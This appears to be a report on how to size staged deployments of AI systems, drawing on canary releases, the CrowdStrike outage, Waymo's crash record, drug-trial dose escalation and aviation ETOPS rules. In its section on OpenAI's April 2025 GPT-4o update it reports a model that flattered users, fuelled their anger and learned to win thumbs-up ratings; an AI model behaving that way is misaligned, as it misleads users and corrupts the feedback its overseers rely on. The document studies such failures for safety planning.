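The rule becomes too harsh later on, because even an acceptably safe car will crash eventually. A car that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. After one accident, the car might be acceptably safe but unlucky, or it might be much more dangerous and have been lucky to last that long. Bishop and colleagues say their method can't distinguish between these cases.

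Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate how long confidence takes to recover after a failure. They consider a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, but some logs record only that it failed, not which kind of failure it was. This missing detail makes no difference while the record is clean.

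After one failure, it matters a great deal whether the assessor distinguishes between the two kinds of failure. In one example, regaining 95% confidence may take about 1,000 times as many further successes when the assessor considers the two kinds separately as when they treat all failures alike. Sometimes no number of successes is enough. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes one kind of mistake, a single mistake of that kind could mean this monitor isn't a good one, and later successes can't remove that possibility.

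Under the paper's method, an assessor can recover confidence after a mishap only with evidence that even good monitors sometimes make each kind of mistake. This requires records that separate the kinds. A company that logs both wrong refunds and leaked bank details simply as "incident" could start expanding again far too soon. Salako and Muhammad add that, without extensions to the method, their results apply only between significant updates.

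### Koopman's objection

Koopman also objects to using the public to build the record. In the abstract of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that bootstrapping from test miles exposes other road users to undue risk, even when it starts from a belief that the system is "probably perfect". He thinks phased releases of software updates have the same problem. Early miles without a mishap don't prove that the system is safe enough to justify the later ones.

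The nine-car example supports his point about proof. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so the example's 13 car-months come to 130,000 kilometres. Cars that crashed 100 times as often as claimed would have an 88% chance of covering that distance without an accident, so the clean record is very weak evidence for the claim.

Bishop and colleagues aim only to keep the risk of each expansion at an accepted level, not to certify that the car is safe for life. Their arithmetic does this if P is right. But each stage in the example carries up to a 10% chance of an accident, and pedestrians who never agreed to the test share that risk. Whether 10% is acceptable is a question about the risk budget.

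Koopman's alternative is to bootstrap on the safety case instead of on testing. Bishop and colleagues describe related work by Koopman and others in which developers use evidence from operation to update the safety case, looking at near misses and other early warnings as well as accidents. Counting near misses can also make bootstrapping depend less on waiting for harm. If near misses are reliably 100 times as common as accidents, a record with no accidents or near misses supports an accident-free period 100 times as long as a record that only shows no accidents. For the refund agent, the company could count each time a separate control blocks a forbidden payment the agent attempted. However, the company would have to know the ratio, and a fault that leads straight to an accident would give no warning.

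### Waymo's record by city and type of road

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has a long record, though not a clean one. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. With that many crashes, Waymo can estimate its injury rate directly and doesn't need bootstrapping. The 95% reduction it reports for serious injuries is less certain because it implies only about three crashes.

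The total combines cities with very different mileage. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix but under nine million in Atlanta. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million earlier miles. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers across four markets, but a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. A company that used the average to justify expanding in Austin would have relied mostly on evidence from other cities.

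A safety record also may not carry over from one type of road to another. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about safety on freeways, where cars travel faster.

A robotaxi company that wants to add freeways should start with a few cars there and build a separate record, unless it can argue that freeways are no more dangerous for its system than the streets it already serves. Separate records also let the company withdraw its cars from freeways if they behave dangerously there and keep operating in the city, provided the same fault can't make them dangerous on city streets.

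## What can a canary release detect?

In a canary release, a software team gives a new version to a small share of users, compares it with the old version, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Many teams do this every day, and a robotaxi company does much the same when it tries a few cars on freeways first. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds before it affected people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, explains that testing beforehand isn't enough because test environments differ from the real service and tests rarely cover every situation. At Google, new software and changed settings trigger most incidents.

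### How a canary release works

In Google's example, the new version of a web service fails on 20% of requests. If the engineers release it to everyone, a fifth of all requests fail until they fix it. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 20% × 5% = 1%. This does less damage but is harder to notice, because 1% can look like ordinary noise. The engineers therefore count errors separately for the canary, which runs the new version, and the control, which runs the old one.

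The canary needs enough traffic to include a representative mix of requests, and it should run long enough to cover busy hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load. The canary and control should run at the same time. If a team compares the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the software or from a change in the users.

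Next, the team chooses what to measure. Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most, starting with those that most clearly show problems for users, such as failed requests and slow responses. Limits that are too loose let bad releases through, while limits that are too strict cause so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore the canary. Google also suggests running the canary in several stages, with a small first stage to catch obvious problems such as crashes and a larger one for measures that need more data. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how the process can widen the release, roll it back or alert a person after the comparison.

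Microsoft calls its stages rings. Its guide to safe deployment gives this example from one of the company's major teams:

| Ring | Who gets the new version | What the team hopes to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Microsoft's own staff | Most of the bugs that affect users |
| 1 | Customers who use many parts of the product | Faults in areas the team doesn't test much |
| 2 | Public accounts, ideally free ones | Problems of scale |
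| 3 | Large internal accounts and European customers | Internal problems of scale, and international problems |
| 4 | Everyone else | Anything left |

Between rings, the team pauses for a "bake time" so that slower faults can appear. Microsoft considers 24 hours enough for most situations. On Azure, its cloud service, Microsoft sets the bake times and required measurements centrally, so the developers who wrote a change don't decide how fast it spreads.

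There is little published evidence on how many incidents canary releases prevent. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice.

### Checking the results as they come in

A team wants to stop a bad canary as soon as the evidence is clear, so it checks the results repeatedly. This raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test. A test designed for a 5% rate achieves it only if the team checks once, after a number of observations fixed in advance. If the team checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19%.

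Sequential tests keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the team looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops them for counts of events such as errors. A simplified, hypothetical version shows the idea. The canary and the control get equal traffic, and the team wants to know whether the new version has tripled the number of errors. If it has, three errors in four should come from the canary. If the versions are equally good, each error is equally likely to come from either. The team starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every error:

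- If the error came from the canary, multiply the score by 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5.
- If the error came from the control, multiply the score by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

When the versions are equally good, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the expected score never rises. Because the score is also positive and starts at 1, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the score after every error and stop the release if it reaches 20, with at most that chance of a false alarm. If the new version has tripled the errors, the score takes about 23 errors on average to reach 20. If every error comes from the canary, it takes eight.

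The same method can count good events, such as successful sign-ins. A drop in these events can reveal a crash that prevents the software from reporting any error. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that Netflix has used sequential tests for its releases and finds that adjusting for differences between devices shortens the test.

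### How many sessions it takes to find a fault

A sequential test saves time when errors are arriving, but it can't find a fault that hasn't occurred yet. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears in one of every 100,000 sessions. The chance of at least one occurrence in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as before. If staff or monitoring software notice only one occurrence in ten, the detectable rate falls to one in a million:

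| Canary sessions | Chance that the fault occurs at least once | Chance that anyone notices it, if they notice one occurrence in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 3 million | Almost 100% | 95% |

Suppose a product has a million sessions a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to a canary. The canary would need to run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, or 300 days if people notice only one occurrence in ten. With a 24-hour bake time, it can reliably detect only faults that occur at least once in about 3,300 sessions, by the rule of three.

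These figures hold only if one occurrence is enough to recognise the fault. That may be true of a leaked bank statement, but not of an error that the old version also makes. If the new version raises the rate of such an error from one in 300,000 sessions to one in 100,000, the sequential test above needs about 23 errors to detect the increase. Collecting them would take about 1.7 million sessions in the canary and as many in the control.

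Making the canary smaller doesn't reduce the number of times a rare fault occurs before somebody notices it. If people notice one occurrence in ten, the fault will occur ten times on average before they do. That takes about 100 days with the 1% canary and one day with a full release. The smaller canary does reduce the number of occurrences after the fault is noticed. If the team needs two days to investigate and roll back, it should expect 0.2 further occurrences with the canary and 20 with the full release.

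A canary can miss slow faults even if they are common. If harm takes two weeks to appear and the company opens a new ring every day, everyone has the new version before the first symptom. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. For an AI agent that spends three days on a task, a one-day canary would end before the agent finished its first task.

Other faults never affect the measures. If an agent sends one customer's bank details to another, the server records a completed task, with no error or delay. Google's calculation of how much harm a canary can do covers only whether the service works, and Google acknowledges in a footnote that it leaves out incidents such as data leaks. Comparing the canary with a control also won't reveal a leak if the old version leaks details at the same rate, because the two groups will look alike. This is one reason Google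 advises teams to use absolute limits as well.

So a clean canary is evidence against faults that are common, fast and visible, but only weak evidence against those that are rare, slow or hidden. A company can measure what share of faults it detects by introducing some deliberately. Microsoft does this in Azure's canary regions to practise detection and recovery. An AI company could plant 50 fake leaks in its agent's logs and count how many its monitoring finds, which would replace the guess of one in ten with a measured rate for that kind of leak.

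### CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update gave CrowdStrike's program new attack patterns to look for. It required 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's tests and earlier updates had allowed any value in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read it.

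Four earlier updates of this type had worked, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists that success among the reasons for releasing the new one. But none of the four had used the 21st position, so their success provided no evidence about the condition that caused the crash.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) that the company had distributed the updates "to all customers in one session". CrowdStrike already released changes to the program itself in stages, starting with its own staff. But it classed these updates as settings rather than code, and sent out 10 to 12 of them every day. Azure's engineers stage both kinds of change because new settings can activate a hidden fault in old code, as happened at CrowdStrike.

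The fault in CrowdStrike's update was common, immediate and easy to see, so even a small first stage would probably have caught it. If 1% of the affected machines had received the update first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A first stage on CrowdStrike's own computers might have spared customers entirely.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Some couldn't stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so people had to fix them by hand. About 99% were back online ten days later. The first stage of a release therefore has to be small enough for the company to accept the damage, even if it can withdraw the update quickly.

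CrowdStrike now tests each of these updates on a canary and then sends it through successive rings, with a waiting period after each. Customers can choose to receive updates early, at the general release, later or not at all. Meyers warned that customers who wait go without the latest information about threats. For the same reason, Microsoft can skip the stages for an urgent security fix and send it to all of Azure at once.

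### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI ran a small live test before it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, and users in the test seemed to like the new version. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

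OpenAI's automated evaluations had also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The live test failed mainly because a model can do well on everything it measured by flattering users. OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and how people use the model. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to get good ratings. Testing with ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

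It is less clear whether a slower release would have helped. OpenAI recognised the problem about two days after everyone had the update, partly from user feedback. Releasing the update to 5% of users for a few days might have produced similar complaints while affecting far fewer people, but OpenAI would still have had to give those complaints more weight than the ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such problems even when live tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

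Model updates are also harder to break into small changes than ordinary software updates. Google wants each release to contain a small, self-contained change, which makes faults easier to trace and reverse. OpenAI had tested several changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that combining them may have made the model sycophantic.

### What experts expected from staged deployment

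*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. One was to release a model to a few users and for a few applications first, then expand access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. Several experts thought this would reveal problems early and give developers time to improve safeguards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes a similar case and adds that a problem may do less harm if developers find it while access is limited.

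Other experts in the survey doubted that a small stage would reveal risks that emerge only at larger scale or among more varied users. Some pointed out that attackers could wait for the full release. Another worry was that a stage could give false assurance if it missed a major risk. Staged deployment was not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues identified as priorities.

The survey measures opinion, and its summary doesn't report how many experts held each view. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and about six of the 76 worked in industry. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well, and neither assumption fits the GPT-4o release.

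That release is good evidence for the worry about false assurance, but weaker evidence for the worry about scale, because the model was probably already flattering people in the small test. Some risks grow with scale because rare failures get more chances to occur, and the forecasting methods of Jones and colleagues can partly predict these from a small sample. Other risks depend on how many people use a system at the same time. For example, if an investment assistant told all its users to sell the same share, the price would change little if 1% of investors used the assistant, but could crash if everyone did.

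A canary that samples 1% of users from everywhere would miss this effect. Concentrating the canary in one place can reveal some problems of scale. Azure's canary regions, for instance, have nearly all of its services, so engineers can see how a change behaves across a whole region. An AI company could give a new agent to everyone in one firm and see how the agents interact. It couldn't test the agents' effect on a national election or a stock market this way.

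Several experts also said that staging would not apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses stages that developers can use before they publish the weights, such as releasing part of the model and keeping the rest private. But researchers don't yet have a good idea of how cheaply outsiders could reconstruct the private part, so the developer may lose control of the model sooner than it planned.

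### Widening by default

On Azure, changes generally continue to spread "only as long as no negative signals surface", so a release widens unless a bad result stops it. With a safety case, the developer may widen the release only if the evidence supports the claim for the next stage.

Suppose the refund agent completes 10,000 canary tasks without an incident, and the company wants to move to a stage of a million tasks. The canary's rule lets it go ahead, but a safety case that allows one expected incident per stage requires it to show that the incident rate is at most one in a million. The canary alone only makes rates above about three in 10,000 implausible, and at that rate the next stage would bring about 300 incidents. The company needs more evidence, a stronger argument or a smaller stage.

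A broken monitor produces no negative signals, so a canary release can keep expanding unless the team also requires proof that the monitor works. But under a safety case, the missing data leaves the next claim unsupported, so the release does not expand.

Widening a release by default is reasonable for most software, because the team can usually return to a known working version and couldn't write a full safety argument for each of 20 releases a day. This default is much harder to defend for a new AI model that can take irreversible actions or cause harm that nobody notices for weeks.

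*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which a developer considers the scope of a deployment while preparing the safeguards and the safety case. According to the policy, small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large, public ones. The developer can then argue for a particular size before release, instead of expanding the deployment until an alarm goes off.

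When the safety case sets a stage's maximum size, a company can still run a canary within that stage. If the canary reveals a problem, the company stops early. Otherwise, it can use the results to support claims about what the canary measured, such as how often the agent attempts a forbidden payment. To support a claim about unnoticed leaks, the company would need other evidence, for example from people who read a random sample of the agent's messages and check who received them.

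## How do medicine and aviation tie exposure to evidence?

A drug company must produce specific evidence before giving a new medicine to more people, and an airline must do the same before flying a twin-engine aircraft farther from an airport. Software teams, by contrast, usually widen a release unless a bad result stops them.

### The phases of a drug trial

In the United States, *Phases of an investigation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, generally divides the testing of a new drug into three phases, which can overlap:

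| Phase | What researchers want to know | People exposed | What they need before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the drug does in the body, and which side effects appear as the dose rises | Usually 20 to 80 | Enough information to design a sound phase 2 study |
| 2 | Whether it works for a particular condition, and its common short-term side effects | Usually no more than several hundred | Preliminary evidence that it works |
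| 3 | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what doctors need to know to prescribe it | Several hundred to several thousand | Approval to sell the drug |

Drug trials get larger from one phase to the next partly because the earlier results look safe enough and partly because answering the next question takes more people. A trial of twenty volunteers can show how long a drug stays in the blood, but not whether it prevents heart attacks.

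The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the safety of participants in every phase of a drug trial. In phases 2 and 3 it also reviews the quality of the science, according to *General principles of the IND submission* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under a rule discussed in the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency can put a phase 2 or 3 study on hold if its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". One commenter wanted the same rule for phase 1, arguing that nobody can judge whether a study is safe without examining its scientific merits. Likewise, a company that widens an AI release without deciding what it will measure exposes more people to risk and may learn nothing from it.

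### How many patients try a long-term medicine

An international guideline known as ICH E1 gives numbers for medicines that people take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten their lives. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) contains the text:

| Patients | Length of treatment | Side effects the trials should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short treatment | Those that affect about 1% of patients within three months |
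| 300 to 600 | Six months | Delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% |
| At least 100 | One year | If no serious one appears, the yearly rate is probably no more than 3% |

The 3% in the last row also comes from the rule of three. The guideline allows smaller numbers of patients for longer treatment because most side effects first appear within a few months.

Nobody expects these trials to measure side effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 trial patients will be harmed. If doctors then prescribe it to a million people, it will seriously harm about 100 of them. Approval can therefore multiply exposure several hundred times in one step, without limiting the number of patients according to the strength of the evidence. ICH E1 hardly adjusts the number of trial patients for how many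 people will later take the drug, except that a smaller trial may be enough when few people have the disease.

The guideline allows regulators to accept less evidence before approval in exchange for more evidence after it. At the time, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to keep monitoring a drug once it was on sale. If none of 500 patients has a particular side effect, that only rules out rates above about 0.6%, compared with 0.2% for 1,500 patients.

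A drug may need to be tested on more patients when its benefit is small, or when only a fraction of those who take it will benefit, as with preventive treatment for healthy people. On this reasoning, an AI feature that saves users a few seconds needs a stronger safety case than one that helps them find a tumour, even if both would have the same number of users.

### Raising the dose

Dose escalation in phase 1 trials is the closest medical equivalent of a rule for sizing deployments, because the results so far determine how much the next patients receive. The designs below come mainly from cancer trials, where patients are seriously ill and doctors accept a fairly high rate of serious side effects to reach a dose that might work.

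The traditional method is the 3+3 design. Three patients get a low dose, and the researchers then follow fixed rules:

- If none of the three has a serious side effect, the next three patients get the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The dose goes up only if none of those three has a serious side effect.
- If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the researchers stop raising the dose and usually settle on the one below.

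If p is the chance that a dose causes a serious side effect in a patient, the chance that the trial moves past that dose is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The probability is 91% for a dose that harms one patient in ten and 17% for a dose that harms half. So the design passes a dangerous dose fairly often. It also leaves most of the data unused, since each decision depends only on the patients at the current dose.

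The statisticians O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method in 1990 to use all the results. Researchers running a trial choose a target risk, such as serious side effects in 30% of patients, and a model of how risk rises with dose. They update the model after each patient or group, and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. The model can underestimate the risk, in which case patients get too high a dose.

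In 1998, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control, in which researchers give the highest dose whose probability of being too toxic stays below a set limit, often 25%.

A simplified, hypothetical trial shows how the three methods differ. The researchers think the drug is equally likely to be mild or harsh, and they regard a dose as too toxic if it causes serious side effects in more than 30% of patients:

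| Dose | Serious side effects if the drug is mild | If it is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 2% | 10% |
| 20 mg | 10% | 25% |
| 40 mg | 20% | 60% |

Three patients take 10 mg and have no serious side effects. There was a 94% chance of this with a mild drug and 73% with a harsh one, so the probability that the drug is harsh falls from 50% to 44%. Three more patients take 20 mg, again without trouble, and it falls to 31%. The researchers now have to decide about 40 mg:

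- Under the 3+3 design they go up, because none of the last three patients had a serious side effect.
- Under the continual reassessment method they also go up. The estimated risk at 40 mg is 69% × 20% + 31% × 60%, or about 32%, which is closer to the 30% target than the 15% estimated for 20 mg.
- Under overdose control they stay at 20 mg, because there is a 31% chance that 40 mg is too toxic. If three more patients do well, that chance falls to 21% and the dose can go up.

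If one of the three patients at 20 mg had experienced a serious side effect, the probability that the drug was harsh would have risen to 57%. The first two methods would then have required three more patients without a serious side effect before the dose could be raised, and overdose control would have required nine more.

An AI company could use overdose control to set the number of tasks in a stage. Suppose it will accept one expected incident per stage, and its assessors have these beliefs about the agent:

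| Incident rate | Probability |
|---|---|
| One in ten million tasks | 60% |
| One in a million | 30% |
| One in 100,000 | 8% |
| One in 10,000 | 2% |

If the company accepts at most a 5% chance that a stage is too large, it can allow 100,000 tasks, because only the worst rate would cause more than one incident. A stage of a million tasks has a 10% chance of being too large.

This rule limits the chance of an overdose but not its size. If the worst rate were one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the company could still run 100,000 tasks, with a 2% chance of 1,000 incidents. This matters less in a trial because only a few patients take each new dose. An AI company would need a second limit, such as the earlier budget for expected incidents.

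Medicine also increases the dose and the number of patients separately. Phase 1 trials raise the dose in tiny groups, and later phases add people at doses that patients tolerated in phase 1. AI companies often change a system's permissions and its number of users together, but they could try a new permission with a few users before offering it to everyone.

### Why the first doses are staggered

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, describes how all six began to have severe reactions within minutes of the first infusion, as their immune cells released large amounts of signalling molecules. They all survived after intensive care, but *Living in LALA land?*, a history of antibody design, reports that some had permanent injuries.

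The starting dose was only a fraction of the level that researchers had predicted from animal studies would do no harm. Scientists later suggested that the antibody's target is distributed differently in monkeys and humans. A safety margin allows for an estimate that is somewhat wrong, but it doesn't help much when the test animal reacts differently from a person, or when an AI model behaves differently in use than in tests.

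*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes that the six men received the drug all at once. If the doctors had treated one man and waited a few hours, they would probably have injured one person instead of six. The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007 in response to the case. Trials now commonly give the first dose at each new level to one person and watch that person before treating the rest of the group.

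Staggering works only if the wait is longer than the harm takes to appear. In 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, died in a trial of another new drug, BIA 10-2474. The European agency then revised its guideline, effective February 2018. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* notes that several earlier trials had studied drugs of the same type. Their good record had not shown that this drug was safe, and the same caution applies to a new AI model from a family with a good record.

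An AI company can stagger its first stage too. The refund agent's first stage allowed 23 users ten tasks each per day for a month. Suppose the agent leaks bank details in one task out of ten. If all 23 users start together, the company should expect 23 leaks on the first day. If it starts with one user and checks that user's records overnight, it should expect one. Like a small canary release, a staggered start gives little protection against rare faults.

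### How far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops over the ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. American rules therefore keep these airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying on one engine, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a longer time under rules known as ETOPS ("extended operations"). The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit rose from 75 minutes for some Caribbean flights in 1977 to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, with longer times on certain routes later.

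The permitted time depends on how often engines of that type shut down in flight. *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the rates for approval on the basis of service experience, averaged over the past 12 months and over every aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine:

| Permitted diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
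|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

A manufacturer whose engines qualify only for 120 minutes must also list fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

Permission to fly twin-engine aircraft far from an airport is the clearest case of a permission that depends on a measured rate. It works partly because the rate counts engine shutdowns rather than crashes. Shutdowns are common enough to count, and they usually harm nobody because the aircraft can normally land safely on one engine. The danger is that the second engine also stops during the diversion. On an eight-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 16 engine-hours, so at a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, there is a 0.032% chance that one stops. If the other then has to run for three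 hours, there is a 0.006% chance that it stops too. If the two failures are independent, both would happen on about two in 100 million flights, which is too rare to measure directly before approving an aircraft.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the current rules, describes the general relationship. The risk of losing both engines to independent causes is proportional to:

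L × D × E²

Here L is the length of the route, D is the average diversion distance and E is the engine failure rate. Because E is squared, halving it cuts the risk to a quarter, so an airline could quadruple L × D without adding risk. For an AI agent with no second line of defence, halving the failure rate only doubles the number of tasks the company can allow.

European regulators preferred a sliding scale, on which the required rate fell from 0.014 to 0.01 per 1,000 flight hours as the diversion time rose from three hours to ten. The FAA chose a single rate of 0.01 for everything beyond three hours. The FAA calculated that independent engine failures are so unlikely at that rate that other dangers matter more. The permitted diversion time therefore depends on whichever system runs out first, such as cargo fire suppression. Similarly, once an AI company's wrong refunds are rare enough, the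 risk of leaks could become the limit on its deployment. More evidence about refunds shouldn't then justify a larger deployment.

### Approval from a record or from an argument

An aircraft normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA will consider its record. At the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, about five shutdowns would be expected in that time. If there were exactly five, the true rate could plausibly be from a third of the limit to more than twice the limit, so even this record measures the rate only roughly. The manufacturer also has to investigate the causes of the shutdowns and, where possible, fix them.

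Manufacturers can also get approval without a service record, a method the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777. The manufacturer has to show that it has removed the relevant flaws of its earlier aircraft, test the engines, and fly full-length diversions. A mixed method requires 15,000 engine-hours of service along with most of that analysis and testing. The Code of Federal Regulations requires closer monitoring of aircraft approved on analysis and tests alone, and their manufacturers must track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. This resembles a safety case that relies on argument at first and gradually shifts to operating evidence. The FAA can rely on the argument because it has decades of experience with what makes engines fail, but AI developers have no comparable experience.

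The airline also needs its own approval. Under the FAA's earlier guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with an aircraft before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180. Today, *Appendix P to Part 121*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires two years of experience at 180 minutes or more, including one at 240, before an airline can go beyond 240. An airline allowed to go beyond 180 minutes must still plan to stay within that limit where possible, and must tell the crew why when it doesn't. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains that longer diversions can add risk, so airlines shouldn't use more of the permitted time than they need.

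The number of ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell by more than half. A permission of this kind can therefore expand greatly without reliability getting worse. The rules may not have caused the improvement, since engine makers had other reasons to build better engines.

### What happens when the shutdown rate rises

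A worse rate leads to an investigation, not an automatic cut in the permitted time. Manufacturers report the worldwide rate every month, or every quarter if it has stayed low. If the rate exceeds the limit, they must issue instructions to airlines to bring it back down. The FAA reviews the fixes and can make them compulsory. It can also withdraw the ETOPS approval.

Airlines have separate limits for their own fleets. *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an airline to review its whole operation if its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours exceeds 0.05 for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.03 up to 180 minutes, or 0.02 beyond that, with an exception for the North Pacific. The airline then has 30 days to report to the FAA. A review makes more sense than an automatic penalty because a small fleet can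 exceed a limit by chance. For example, an airline whose engines run for 80,000 hours a year with a true rate of 0.02 would have three or more shutdowns, and so exceed 0.03, in about one year out of five.

In 2018 the FAA cut the ETOPS limit from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines, according to AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Several of these engines had failed over the previous year, but the FAA made the cut because of a newly discovered way for them to fail. When one engine stops, the pilots normally run the other at higher thrust. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that, at some temperatures and altitudes, high thrust made a set of compressor blades vibrate until they could crack and break. The failure of one engine therefore made the failure of the other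 more likely, whereas the calculation that squares E assumes that the two failures are independent.

The FAA could not have judged from the shutdown rate alone how much the risk had changed. If, hypothetically, the second engine had a 1% chance of failing during a diversion, instead of the 0.006% above, the risk of losing both engines would be more than 160 times higher, but the overall shutdown rate would barely change. The FAA put the limit into effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment, and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. Most of the affected aircraft could keep flying but had to stay closer to airports.

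### Where AI differs

A drug company gives patients the same molecule in phase 3 as in phase 1, and an ETOPS approval applies to a particular airframe and engine in a listed configuration. AI companies often replace or retrain a model within months, so a 12-month average may combine several different systems. Aircraft change too, but engineers can usually tell which parts a change affects. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft without changing the engine type, the FAA may let the manufacturer track problems only in the systems it changed. A developer that retrains a model can't narrow its checks this way, because any of the model's behaviour may have changed.

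Trial participants agree to the risk, and most of the harm a drug can do falls on the people who take it. An AI agent can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as a customer whose bank details it sends to a stranger. This difference weakens the comparison with medicine more than the one with aviation. Airline passengers choose to fly, but hardly any know the engines' shutdown rate or could judge whether it is low enough. The FAA decides that for them. An AI company can't use its users' consent to justify a risk to outsiders, which is one more reason for a regulator to set the risk budget.

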